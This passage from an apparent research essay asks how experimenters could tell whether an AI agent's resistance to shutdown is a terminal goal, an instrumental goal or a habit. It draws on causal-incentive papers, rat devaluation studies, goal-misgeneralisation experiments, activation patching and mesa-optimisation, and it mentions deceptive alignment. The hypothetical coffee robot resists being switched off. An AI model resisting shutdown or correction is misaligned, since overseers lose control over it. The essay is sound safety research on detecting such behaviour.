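By this definition, GPT-4 intended both that the user say "monkey" and that the user say "banana", although the prompt made "monkey" useful only as a step towards "banana". The plane owner likewise intends both the explosion and the insurance payment. Ward and colleagues deliberately count anyone who intends an end as also intending the steps that lead to it. In their example, a coffee robot gets beans, operates the espresso machine and resists being switched off, and it intends all three if they are its means of making the coffee.

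The same is true of the instrumental control incentive, an earlier concept that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define in *Agent Incentives*. Roughly, an agent has this incentive over a variable if, under every optimal policy, changing only the agent's effect on that variable would change the agent's expected utility. They prove that a causal diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision through the variable to a utility. Ward and colleagues prove the corresponding result for intention.

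Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on. The system has an "instrumental control incentive" over the opinions, which are a means, and also over the clicks, which are its objective. The word "instrumental" in this term therefore doesn't separate means from ends.

Control incentives also differ from intentions, because they depend on what optimal policies would gain from influencing a variable, while intentions concern why an agent follows the policy it does. Showing that a task gives optimal policies an incentive to survive would not show that a network trained on it avoids shutdown for that reason.

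If the coffee robot values survival only as a means, survival affects its utility only through the coffee. If it also values survival as an end, survival affects its utility directly as well. Guaranteeing the robot's survival removes its reason to resist in both cases, so we can't tell from the result whether the direct effect exists.

### Guaranteeing the further goal as well

To find the direct arrow, an experimenter has to break the path through the coffee. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a general procedure for this. The experimenter stops a variable from affecting anything else, then checks whether the agent still adapts to changes in how that variable behaves. If it does, Kenton and colleagues infer that the agent values the variable in itself, and they call the corresponding link in their diagram "terminal".

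Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

while going left gives it a chance of only 0.3. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped the wrong way more often than not, a mouse that knew this would try to go left instead. But suppose the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, so that the mouse is equally likely to get it wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice. Its position mattered only because of the cheese.

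*Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024) describes a similar procedure for human action, but it blocks outcomes instead of guaranteeing them. People who practise sport lose weight, become fit and live longer, and some win medals. To find out whether medals are the reason, one could bar people from competitions and see whether they practise as much as before. Weight loss is harder to test because, in Compagno's model, people become fit by losing weight, so preventing weight loss would also prevent fitness. He suggests blocking fitness while allowing weight loss. If people carry on practising, fitness and whatever follows from it were not their reason.

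Survival raises the same difficulty. Switching the robot off takes away both its survival and the coffee, so an experimenter who wants to know whether survival matters in itself has to change something about the coffee instead. None of these papers tests survival this way. The two-part test below extends their methods to survival.

1. Guarantee the robot's survival, whatever it does. If it stops resisting, survival was at least part of its reason for resisting.
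2. Withdraw that guarantee, and guarantee the coffee instead. If the robot still resists, something other than the coffee gives it a reason to survive.

Suppose the coffee is worth 10 to the robot, survival in itself is worth *w*, and resisting shutdown is worth −2. Someone will switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee unless it resists, and resisting always works. The table compares a robot for which *w* = 0 with one for which *w* = 3.

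| Situation | Robot with *w* = 0 | Robot with *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing guaranteed | Resisting 8, complying 0: resists | Resisting 11, complying 0: resists |
| Survival guaranteed | Resisting 8, complying 10: complies | Resisting 11, complying 13: complies |
| Coffee guaranteed | Resisting 8, complying 10: complies | Resisting 11, complying 10: resists |

The robots behave identically until the experimenter guarantees the coffee. Then only the robot that values survival in itself goes on resisting.

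The result depends on the cost of resisting. If resisting costs 5 instead of 2, both robots still resist when the coffee isn't guaranteed, because resisting gives them totals of 5 and 8 while complying gives them 0. But once the coffee is guaranteed, the robot with *w* = 3 gets 8 by resisting and 10 by complying, so it complies. It still values survival for its own sake, but an observer who tested it only at this cost would conclude that it valued survival only as a means.

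With the coffee guaranteed, a robot in this example resists only if *w* is greater than *c*. The chance of shutdown also matters. Guaranteeing the coffee makes *p* and *q* equal in the earlier inequality, (*p* − *q*) + *s*(*r* − *t*) > *c*, which leaves *s*(*r* − *t*) > *c*, where *s* is the table's *w*. If there is a one in ten chance that anyone will press the switch, resisting raises the robot's chance of survival by only 0.1, and the robot with *w* = 3 will resist only if *c* is below 0.3. A sensitive test therefore makes shutdown likely and *c* small. The experimenter can also estimate *w* by raising *c* step by step until the robot stops resisting.

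An observer can make the opposite mistake if the robot doubts the guarantee. Suppose *w* = 0 and resisting costs 2, but the robot thinks there is only a 70 per cent chance that the coffee will arrive without it. Complying is then worth 7 and resisting is worth 8, so the robot resists. The observer might conclude that it values survival in itself, when it is only protecting the coffee. The robot must be at least 80 per cent sure of the coffee before complying is as good as resisting. The test reveals nothing if the experimenter keeps the guarantee secret. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that an agent can take into account when it settles on a policy from changes that come too late for it to adapt.

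The second part of the test could be applied to a language model using GPT-4's word game. An experimenter could let the user say "banana" at the start and then see whether GPT-4 still tried to get them to say "monkey". If it stopped, that would be evidence that "monkey" was only a means. Ward and colleagues fixed "banana" in the simpler game but do not report doing so in the game with "monkey".

### Three ways to change a network's goal

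In the table, an experimenter can alter the robot's goal by changing a number. With a trained network, "changing the goal" could mean changing one of its inputs, editing the network itself or retraining it on a different reward.

Some policies receive their goal as an input, such as a language model's prompt or a code for the drink a robot should fetch. An experimenter can change this input and compare the same network's behaviour under two goals. A policy trained only to fetch coffee has no goal input, but the experimenter could fulfil its training goal by putting a cup of coffee on the desk where the network can observe it. However, training may never have included someone reaching for the off switch when the coffee was already there, so the network's behaviour may depend on how it handles an unfamiliar situation.

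**Editing the network.** The experimenter alters the weights, or the network's internal activity while it runs, so that whatever represented coffee as the goal now represents something else. This could work even for a policy with no goal input. But the experimenter would first have to locate the goal inside the network, and there may be no separate part that represents it. An edit could also damage the network's ability to recognise the switch, in which case the robot would stop resisting whether its self-preservation was terminal or instrumental.

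Developers could retrain the robot with a reward for fetching tea, or for something that doesn't require it to stay on, and see whether it still resists shutdown. This mainly tests the training process. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. An existing thermostat would not adapt if its heater started to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known this would happen. By this definition, the training process together with the policy it produces is an agent, but a frozen policy generally is not.

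Retraining also brings back the problem with defining a network's ends by its training reward. If the new reward penalizes resistance and resistance brings no benefit, enough training should remove it whether the original network treated survival as a means or as an end. If some resistance remains, it may be because training stopped too soon. In either case, the experimenter has examined a network whose weights differ from the original's.

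Evidence about conversion has to come from tests that keep the weights fixed. Suppose the coffee robot complies at an early checkpoint when the coffee is guaranteed, but resists at a later one under the same conditions. That would be some evidence that survival had become an end during training. For a language model, the experimenter can run the comparison by changing the prompt. Ward and colleagues rely on this kind of adaptation to the prompt when they treat GPT-4 as an agent even though its weights stay fixed.

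### When behaviour changes for another reason

Ward and colleagues also report a case in which their definition may give the wrong answer. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that contained instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and GPT-4 translated it into English. When the user made the same request but added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user how to make C-4, because it refused when the user said they already knew.

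The first of their two explanations is that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the added sentence mentioned it. They compare this to a man who plans to kill his uncle and, on the way to his uncle's house, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. If this explanation is right, the definition attributes to GPT-4 an intention it did not have, because the experimenters' model of the situation differs from GPT-4's.

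The other explanation is that GPT-4 understood the text from the start, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to being harmless and less to being helpful. Ward and colleagues allow that, if so, GPT-4 may have intended to teach the user. But under either explanation, GPT-4 refused because the new sentence mentioned C-4, not because the user no longer needed teaching, so the change in its reply is poor evidence of what it intended.

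Tests of self-preservation are open to the same mistake. Suppose a language-model agent resists shutdown, but complies once the prompt includes a sentence saying that another system has finished its task. The model may comply because its goal has been met, but the added sentence could also remind it of its instructions about human oversight or make the scenario look like a test. Experimenters can reduce the problem by comparing prompts in which the task is finished with prompts in which it isn't, keeping the wording as similar as possible. They can also check whether other ways of saying that the task is finished have the same effect.

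### Goals that nobody tested

Suppose the coffee robot also has to deliver the post, which it values at 4, and that it places no value on survival itself. Resisting takes 2 off its total. An experimenter who doesn't know about the post guarantees the coffee. The robot gets 10 + 4 − 2 = 12 by resisting and 10 by complying, so it resists, just like the robot that values survival for its own sake. If the experimenter then guarantees the post as well, complying is worth 14 and resisting is still worth 12, so the robot complies.

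Kenton and colleagues point out that if an investigator leaves one of an agent's real utilities out of the model, their procedure will instead label the variables that lead directly to it as utilities. In a model that includes survival and coffee but not the post, for example, survival would look like something the robot values in itself. They conclude that whether a variable counts as a utility depends on which other variables the investigator has included.

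The experimenter also has to guarantee both goals at the same time. If only the coffee or only the post is guaranteed, the robot still has the other goal as a reason to survive, so it resists in both tests. This could make survival look independent of either goal, although the robot stops resisting when both are guaranteed together.

Even a single goal can be hard to fulfil completely. A robot that cares about tomorrow's coffee has a reason to stay on after today's cup arrives. If its goal is to be the one that brings the coffee, a cup from another robot does not fulfil it. The robot must be running to fulfil that goal, so an experimenter would have to remove the goal rather than fulfil it.

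Residual avoidance is shutdown avoidance that remains after an experimenter has fulfilled or removed every tested goal. Calling it terminal means claiming that no other goal explains it, including untested ones. The designers of a small simulation know every variable, so they may be able to test every possible goal, but no one has a complete list of possible goals for a language model trained on a vast range of text and tasks. Each further test that leaves the avoidance in place makes the terminal explanation more plausible, but finding another goal that explains the avoidance could overturn it.

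## Telling an end apart from a habit

Residual avoidance may be a habit with no goal behind it. A habit is a response triggered by a situation in which it once brought reward, whatever its outcome is now worth. Suppose the coffee robot learned in training to step back whenever a hand reached for its switch, because stepping back let it deliver the coffee. It might still step back after delivering the coffee, just as a robot that valued survival for its own sake would. Psychologists found the same ambiguity in rats that kept working for food they no longer wanted.

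### Making the food worthless

The standard method is outcome devaluation. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1981 paper by Adams and Dickinson among the founding studies. The method has three steps.

1. The experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food worthless to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness.
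3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

The last step has to withhold the food because, if pressing still delivered it, the rat could learn from those presses that pressing now brings something nasty. Without the food, the rat can cut back only by combining two things it already knows, that pressing brings this food and that the food is no longer worth having.

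*Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons* (2021) describes a typical procedure. The rats could drink a sugar solution for 30 minutes on each of three consecutive days. Half then got an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and the other half got harmless saline. The researchers later put the lever back for ten minutes at a time and counted the presses, without providing any sugar.

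Some rats change their behaviour when a reward loses its value. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* (2016), rats had learned to press two levers, each for a different food. After eating their fill of one food, they pressed its lever less than the other, even though neither lever was delivering anything at the time. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed, because the animal chooses the action for the outcome it expects.

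Other rats keep pressing the lever, which Carvalho and colleagues say tends to happen after extensive training or damage to the prefrontal cortex. Rats with moderate training or a complex task tend to stop. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* (2013) describes rats that kept pressing at the usual rate even though the food had lost its value to them. They showed this loss by checking the food tray less often than rats whose food was still good.

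### Habit or love of pressing?

A rat that keeps pressing a lever might have come to like pressing it. Like Mill's miser with money, it would then value for its own sake something it first valued only as a means, in this case to food. Researchers nevertheless usually call the behaviour a habit, for several reasons.

The pressing depends closely on the situation. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats learned which of two levers went with which signal. After their food was devalued, they still pressed the matching lever far more than the other, and as often as rats whose food had not been devalued. A general fondness for pressing levers would not explain why they chose the matching one.

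When the levers in the same study delivered food again, the rats with an aversion to it also pressed less than the others. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rat that enjoyed pressing might also stop if every press brought nauseating food.

*Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which experimenters disrupted the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, and the animals' actions remained sensitive to devaluation. So the persistence of habits seems to depend on a system partly separate from the one that weighs outcomes.

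Finally, the habit explanation assumes less. Reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response, and the link contains no record of what the reward was. This is enough to explain why the rat presses for food it doesn't want.

None of this directly tests whether the rat would do anything else in order to press the lever. An experimenter could test this by putting the lever behind a door that the rat had never had to open. The rat would have a reason to open the door if pressing were an end for it, but not if pressing were only a habit, because nothing would trigger the habit until the rat saw the lever.

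If a policy still avoids shutdown after its goal is void, self-preservation could again be either an end or a habit. The same is true if the policy complies with shutdown at one checkpoint and resists it at a later one, even if the coffee is guaranteed both times. Self-preservation may have changed from a means into an end, or a habit may have formed during long training, as habits do in rats.

### How a network could store a habit

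Carvalho and colleagues describe two broad kinds of reinforcement learning that correspond to these two patterns in rats. A model-based agent has a model of what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and uses it to work out the best action when it needs one. A model-free agent skips this calculation and looks up a stored value or preference for each action.

Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 10 to the robot, and someone is reaching for its off switch. Stepping back carries a penalty of 1 and gives the robot a 90 per cent chance of delivering the coffee, while standing still gives it a 10 per cent chance. The expected value of stepping back is then 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and the expected value of standing still is 0.1 × 10 = 1.

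Now the coffee becomes worthless. A model-based robot whose model includes this change recalculates, gets −1 for stepping back and 0 for standing still, and lets the person switch it off. A model-free robot still stores the old values of 8 and 1, so it steps back. Further experience could correct these values, but if the robot's weights are frozen, they will not change. A policy network trained by the update rule *A* · ∇ log π(*a* | *o*) need not store such values at all, and may have only a high probability of stepping back when it observes a hand.

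Carvalho and colleagues describe a 2005 model by Daw and others that suggests why longer training favours habits. In the model, the brain uses whichever system gives the more certain estimate. Stored values are unreliable at first but improve with practice, so the brain gradually comes to rely on them.

This doesn't mean that every network trained by a model-free method has only habits. Mugan and colleagues note that some deep networks show planning-like abilities after millions of trials. "Model-free" describes how training changed the weights, and the resulting network may still compute its choices from expected outcomes.

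### Does the agent find another way?

Another test is to keep the goal the same but change what the agent's actions lead to. Mugan and colleagues list this among the three classic tests of habit, alongside devaluation and changing how likely an action is to bring reward. An agent that relies on stored responses may keep trying a path to its goal after it has been blocked.

To apply this to survival, an experimenter makes the familiar way of avoiding shutdown fail and provides an unfamiliar one. Suppose a robot steps back whenever a person reaches for its switch, and the person now goes to pull its plug out of the wall instead. Stepping back won't prevent this, but closing a door would. A robot that pursues survival, whether as a means or as an end, has a reason to close the door, while a robot with only the habit steps back if it sees a hand and still loses power.

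The two tests together give four cases.

| | Finds new ways to stay on | Repeats only familiar ways |
|---|---|---|
| **Stops avoiding shutdown when its goal is fulfilled or removed** | Survival is an instrumental goal | Survival is part of a stored routine |
| **Goes on avoiding shutdown** | Survival is a terminal goal | Avoiding shutdown is a habit |

The experimenter has to run the tests together, because separate tests can make an instrumental goal and a leftover habit look like a terminal goal. For example, a robot might close the door to avoid being switched off when the coffee is at stake. When the coffee is guaranteed, it still steps back from hands but never touches the door. Separate tests would show that it finds new ways to stay on and that it avoids shutdown even when the coffee is guaranteed, but it closes the door only for the coffee and steps back out of habit. Evidence of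 a terminal goal would require the robot to find a new way to stay on while the coffee is guaranteed. The robot in the earlier calculation resisted shutdown in this condition, but it has not yet met that standard.

A robot can also fail to find a new way to avoid shutdown because it lacks the skill. If it has never learned to handle doors, its failure to close one is weak evidence about its goals. The experimenter can check whether it closes doors for other reasons, such as keeping a draught off the coffee. Conversely, a robot that practised escaping from switches, plugs and remote controls might have a habit for each and pass any test that used one of them. The test therefore needs a way to avoid shutdown that was absent from training but is within the robot's abilities.

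### Sensitive to the goal but rigid in its means

The top right cell of the table may look odd, because an agent that responds to its goal might be expected to adapt its means too. But an agent can keep its knowledge of what things are worth separate from its knowledge of what leads to what, and store the latter in a form that is hard to revise. Carvalho and colleagues describe one such scheme, the successor representation. For each situation *s*, the agent stores how often it expects to be in every other situation *s̃* later on, with distant visits counting for less. It then calculates the value of *s* as

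*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s̃*) · *R*(*s̃*),

where *M* is the stored expectation, *R* is the current reward in each later situation, and the sum runs over all of them.

For simplicity, this coffee example leaves out the discount. The robot stores an expectation of 0.9 that coffee will be delivered if it steps back, and 0.1 if it stands still. If coffee becomes worthless, only *R* changes. The robot then multiplies 0.9 by 0 instead of 10, subtracts the penalty of 1 for stepping back, and immediately prefers to stand still.

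If coffee keeps its value but the person heads for the plug, the stored 0.9 is wrong. The robot still calculates a value of 8 for stepping back, although stepping back no longer protects the coffee. It has no stored prediction that closing the door would help. Mugan and colleagues likewise say that the successor representation adjusts quickly to devaluation but slowly to a change in what actions lead to.

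Action chains, which are series of steps that an agent stores and selects as a unit, can have a similar effect. A person plaiting hair uses one when they don't think about each movement. Mugan and colleagues explain that an agent can quickly drop a whole chain when its outcome loses value, but does badly if a step inside the chain stops leading to the next one. A coffee robot might have a chain for fetching coffee that includes stepping round anyone near its off switch. It would avoid shutdown only while fetching coffee, and only by stepping round people.

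### A devaluation experiment for machines

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a version of outcome devaluation for AI agents. Their subject is compulsive behaviour in people, and they did not run the experiment.

An experimenter trains one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, and each learns by trial and error which responses earn which outcomes. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate training phase or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The final test gives no feedback, so the agent can't learn from it. Telling the agent is better for studying conversion, because the agent's weights can stay the same.

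Someone may keep responding for a worthless outcome because their habits have become too strong, or because their goal-directed control is weak and they have a poor record of which response earns what. Schulz and Scheuber use the experiment to compare these two explanations. Some human evidence points to weak control. In a study by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy people, but they knew less about which outcome each response earned and more often kept responding for outcomes they had been told were worthless. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits in healthy people through very long training, and failed each time. We therefore can't assume that long training affects people as it does rats, let alone that it affects networks that way.

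For an agent that keeps responding, the two explanations make these predictions.

| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | Persists after both | Persists only after long training |
| Ask which outcome each response earns | Knows little | Knows |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | Still persists | Stops responding for the worthless outcome |

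Schulz and Scheuber put most weight on the last row. Devaluation tasks are so simple that a network can solve them in many ways, so its behaviour alone does little to narrow down the explanations. A language model might also produce the pattern that the excess-habit explanation predicts by imitating published writing about habits, which describes that pattern. As a control, they would give an untrained copy a written description of the training history. If that copy behaved in the same way, the experiment could not show that training had produced a habit.

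Research on learned helplessness shows how long behaviour can leave such a question open. Dogs that received shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades, psychologists thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. But passivity might instead be the default response to prolonged shock, which animals learn to suppress when they have control. Both explanations fitted every shock experiment until Amat and colleagues silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were turning a wheel to end their shocks. A day later, these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, which is what the second explanation predicted.

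A third possibility, not in the table, is that the agent values the response for its own sake. Such an agent could know that the old outcome was worthless, and would presumably keep responding after the experimenter silenced the pathway from cue to response. Neither explanation in the table predicts this combination. For shutdown avoidance, it would be much better evidence of a terminal goal than persistence alone. However, as Schulz and Scheuber say of their own test, the experimenter can silence the pathway only if they can tell the agent's habit component apart from its goal-directed one.

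### Keys that open nothing

In two experiments from 2021 and 2022, trained networks kept pursuing a means after it had stopped being useful. The experiments are of historical interest, since each used networks that learned a single simple game from scratch. But the experimenters could control exactly when the means was useful, so these are good cases for the table.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a maze game called Keys and Chests. The agent picks up keys by walking over them. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and uses up a key. Only opening a chest earns reward.

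The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that gathered every key while visiting chests along the way would score well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to gather all of them before opening the last chest. Koch and colleagues point out that this brought no extra reward and, by delaying the last chest, lowered the agent's discounted total, in which later reward counts for less.

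This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent in a new situation competently pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to gather keys because keys appear more often than rewards and were correlated with them in training.

According to the appendix, the agent trained for 200 million steps with a discount of 0.999. At that rate, a detour that delays a chest by 100 steps reduces the chest's value by only about 10 per cent. A plot of the agent's average reward shows it doing much worse on the test mazes than on the training mazes. This gap can't be attributed to the detours alone, because the agent can't open more chests than there are keys or chests in the maze, and that limit may have differed between the two sets.

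The agent's most revealing mistake was trying to collect the icons in the top right corner of the screen, which show the keys it is carrying. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game doing this, leaving chests unopened. It already had those keys, and trying to reach the icons could not get it any more. This suggests that the network was responding to the look of a key rather than pursuing having keys as an end.

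The mistake isn't conclusive, because an agent that wanted keys for their own sake might also chase the icons if it took them for keys in the maze. According to the appendix, the network had no memory and saw only one frame at a time, so it couldn't notice that its earlier attempts had failed. Still, a response to a visual feature explains why the network collected surplus keys and chased the icons, without also assuming that it had an end and a false belief.

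It is also unclear which column of the table the agent belongs in. It reached keys in many different mazes, so it was not repeating a fixed series of movements, but it had been trained to find its way through mazes. Nobody tested whether it would switch to a different way of getting keys if its usual one was blocked.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, came closer to a goal-change test. Their agents moved around a 14-by-14 grid that started with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Each apple earned 1 point. Each collision with a monster lost the agent 1 point unless it was carrying a shield, in which case the collision destroyed the monster and used up the shield. Picking up a shield earned no points. The best strategy was to focus on shields while monsters remained, and on apples once the monsters were gone.

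The researchers trained agents on games of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on 200-step games. There are almost always monsters in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step games had little experience of a grid without them. In the longer test games, these agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and they ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games.

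Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. After the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random, which suggests that they were no longer seeking shields. For each training length, the researchers discarded the best and worst of ten networks and averaged the other eight.

With no monsters left, a shield can't make the agent any safer. The agents trained on 25 steps at least partly fail this test. Shah and colleagues place these agents between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there are monsters, so the rows of the table are better read as the two ends of a scale.

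The agents trained on longer games may not have treated shields as a means either. They had often experienced a grid without monsters, and could have learned two habits, collecting shields when a monster is in view and collecting apples when none is. A coffee robot could pass a goal-change test in the same way. If its training often included shutdown with a cup already on the desk, it might have learned just to comply when it sees a cup. An experimenter can guard against this by fulfilling the goal in a way that training didn't cover.

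Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern without any reinforcement learning. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown letters, in which the computer asks for each letter's value before answering. When then asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer, even though there was no missing value to find. The examples had all included questions, and the model continued the pattern. Few people would conclude that it valued asking questions for its own sake.

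Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation in terms of behaviour that is consistent with a goal, meaning that the model performs well when judged by that goal. They say explicitly that the model need not represent the goal internally or have a "desire" to pursue it. Calling key-gathering or shield-gathering a misgeneralised goal therefore leaves open whether it is an end or a habit.

Neither experiment tested the conversion claim. Koch and colleagues made some keys useless but left the chests as valuable as before, so they didn't test whether the agent would still gather keys when it had no reason to want a chest. Neither group offered its agents an unfamiliar way of getting a key or a shield. Neither showed that an agent had first treated the object as a means and only later pursued it for its own sake, which would require comparing checkpoints. The agents trained on 25-step games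 may have preferred shields in every situation from the start.

Survival was not at stake in either game. Keys opened chests and had no effect on whether the agent kept running. Shields protected the agent's score rather than its survival, since an agent hit by a monster lost a point and played on. Even if the agents had pursued shields as an end, they would not have been pursuing their own continued operation.

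### Training on the cases that separate means from ends

The agents trained on 100 steps did better because their training included situations in which shields were useless. Such situations may be rare in a more complicated environment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when they are rare and how training could make more use of them.

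Ordinary training maximises the average score over all training levels. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and gathering every key is the best policy on 99 per cent of levels but scores 0 on the rest. Its average is then at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can be almost optimal on average if the levels that separate the two goals are rare enough.

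They propose minimising the largest expected regret instead. The regret of a policy on a level is

best achievable score − the policy's score.

In the example, the policy's regret is 0 on most levels, but on the rare ones it equals the best achievable score. A method that selects the levels with the highest regret will train the agent on those rare levels until it does well on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose maximum regret is within a small margin of the minimum is also within that margin of the best possible score on any mixture of the available levels, however often keys are useless.

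Their experiments include a new version of Keys and Chests, in which most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. At most three chests can be opened in either kind, so the two are easier to compare than in the original game. With ordinary training, the agent overvalued keys until about 10 per cent of the training levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

Regret-based methods mostly did better, but they require the best achievable score on each level. When the researchers calculated that score exactly, their strongest method worked in all three games even if only one training level in 100,000 separated the goals. When the method used the agent's best score so far instead, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce in the levels that separate the goals, so the agent seldom scores well there by chance. The method then underestimates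 how much the agent could improve and passes over those levels.

To apply this to shutdown, developers would need training situations in which staying on no longer helps with the task, and a reward that correctly favours complying with shutdown in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels and that developers can train on them. If enough of this training removed shutdown avoidance, the policy would be safer, but, as with any retraining on a new reward, the developers wouldn't know whether they had removed an end or a habit.

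## Looking for ends and means inside the network

A coffee robot that steps back from a hand reaching for its switch may be protecting the coffee, protecting itself or following a habit. Behavioural tests can separate these only if the experimenter fulfils every goal the robot has and offers it a way out that it has never practised. An investigator with access to the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it runs, can instead trace how the sight of the hand leads to the step back. There are at least three possible routes:

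- The sight of the hand triggers the step back directly.
- The network predicts its own shutdown, predicts that the coffee will then not arrive, and steps back because of the coffee.
- The network predicts its own shutdown and steps back because of that.

These routes suggest a definition based on how the network works. Survival is a means if the network's prediction of whether it will keep running influences its actions through a representation of another goal and a prediction that survival serves that goal. Survival is an end if the influence remains after an investigator cuts those paths. A network with only the direct link from "hand" to "step back" doesn't predict whether it will keep running, so survival is neither a means nor an end for it.

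Suppose again that the coffee is worth 10, resisting carries a penalty of 2, and shutdown is certain unless the robot resists. The investigator first cuts the path through the coffee. With that path still cut, the investigator then makes the network predict that the robot will stay on whether or not it resists. The table shows how much each robot gains by resisting rather than complying.

| Robot | Nothing cut | Coffee path cut | Coffee path cut and survival predicted either way |
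|---|---|---|---|
| Survival is a means | 10 − 2 = 8: resists | −2: complies | −2: complies |
| Survival is also an end, worth 3 | 10 + 3 − 2 = 11: resists | 3 − 2 = 1: resists | −2: complies |
| Stepping back is a habit | Resists | Resists | Resists |

The last column separates an end from a habit, as the unfamiliar door did in the behavioural tests. A robot with the kind of stored routine described earlier would comply once the coffee path was cut, but it would contain no prediction about survival for the investigator to change.

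### How to cut a path

Activation patching cuts a path by copying activations from one run of the network into another.

1. The investigator shows the network a scene in which the coffee is already on the desk, and records the activations that seem to represent whether there is coffee left to deliver.
2. The investigator shows it a scene in which the coffee has not arrived and a hand is reaching for the switch.
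3. During this second run, the investigator overwrites those activations with the recorded ones and lets the rest of the network compute its output as usual.

If the robot now stands still, the overwritten activations were part of the reason it stepped back. Steering is similar, but it adds something to the activations instead of replacing them:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

Here *h* is the original set of activations, *v* is often the difference between the activations in two situations, and α sets the strength and direction of the change.

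Patching has an advantage over telling the robot that its coffee will arrive, because it leaves the scene unchanged. The robot doesn't have to believe a guarantee, and a language model doesn't read an extra sentence that might remind it of something else. But the investigator has to find every activation that carries the coffee's influence. If the edit misses a second copy of the information, the robot will go on resisting for the sake of the coffee, and survival will look like an end. If the edit damages the network's recognition of the hand, the robot may stop resisting for that reason, and survival will look like a means.

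### A planner with a stored objective

The definition fits best if the network contains a planner and a stored objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it uses is its mesa-objective. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

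Suppose the coffee robot is a mesa-optimiser. It predicts what would happen if it stepped back and if it stood still, and scores both predictions with its stored objective. Survival is an end if the objective itself scores it, and a means if it appears only in the predictions. The weight *s* in the earlier inequality would be a real part of the network, and an investigator could look for conversion by comparing *s* across checkpoints.

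Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from a system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap arguably has a behavioural objective, though it may be only to behave like a bottle cap. A network has a mesa-objective only if it performs search, and they say that a trained network need not have one. They assume that search makes a system's objective coherent, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherence.

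They also describe deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser pursues its training objective only as a means to a different objective of its own. Like the conversion claim, this assumes that the network keeps its means separate from its ends.

The definition can give a questionable result even for a planner, if it doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose the robot plans three steps at a time and the coffee machine is ten steps away. None of its plans reaches the coffee, so it scores each plan by a stored estimate of how promising the plan's final situation is, which is 9 if the robot is still on and 0 if it is off. Training produced the 9 only because staying on usually led to coffee. But the number is now fixed, and removing the network's representation of coffee won't change it, so by the definition, survival is an end for this robot.

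### A critic and an actor that disagree

A critic also stores estimates of this kind. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the Keys and Chests paper, examines the critic of the agent that learned to run right instead of collecting its coin. In this game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level with enemies and obstacles, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

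The researchers averaged the critic's estimates over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

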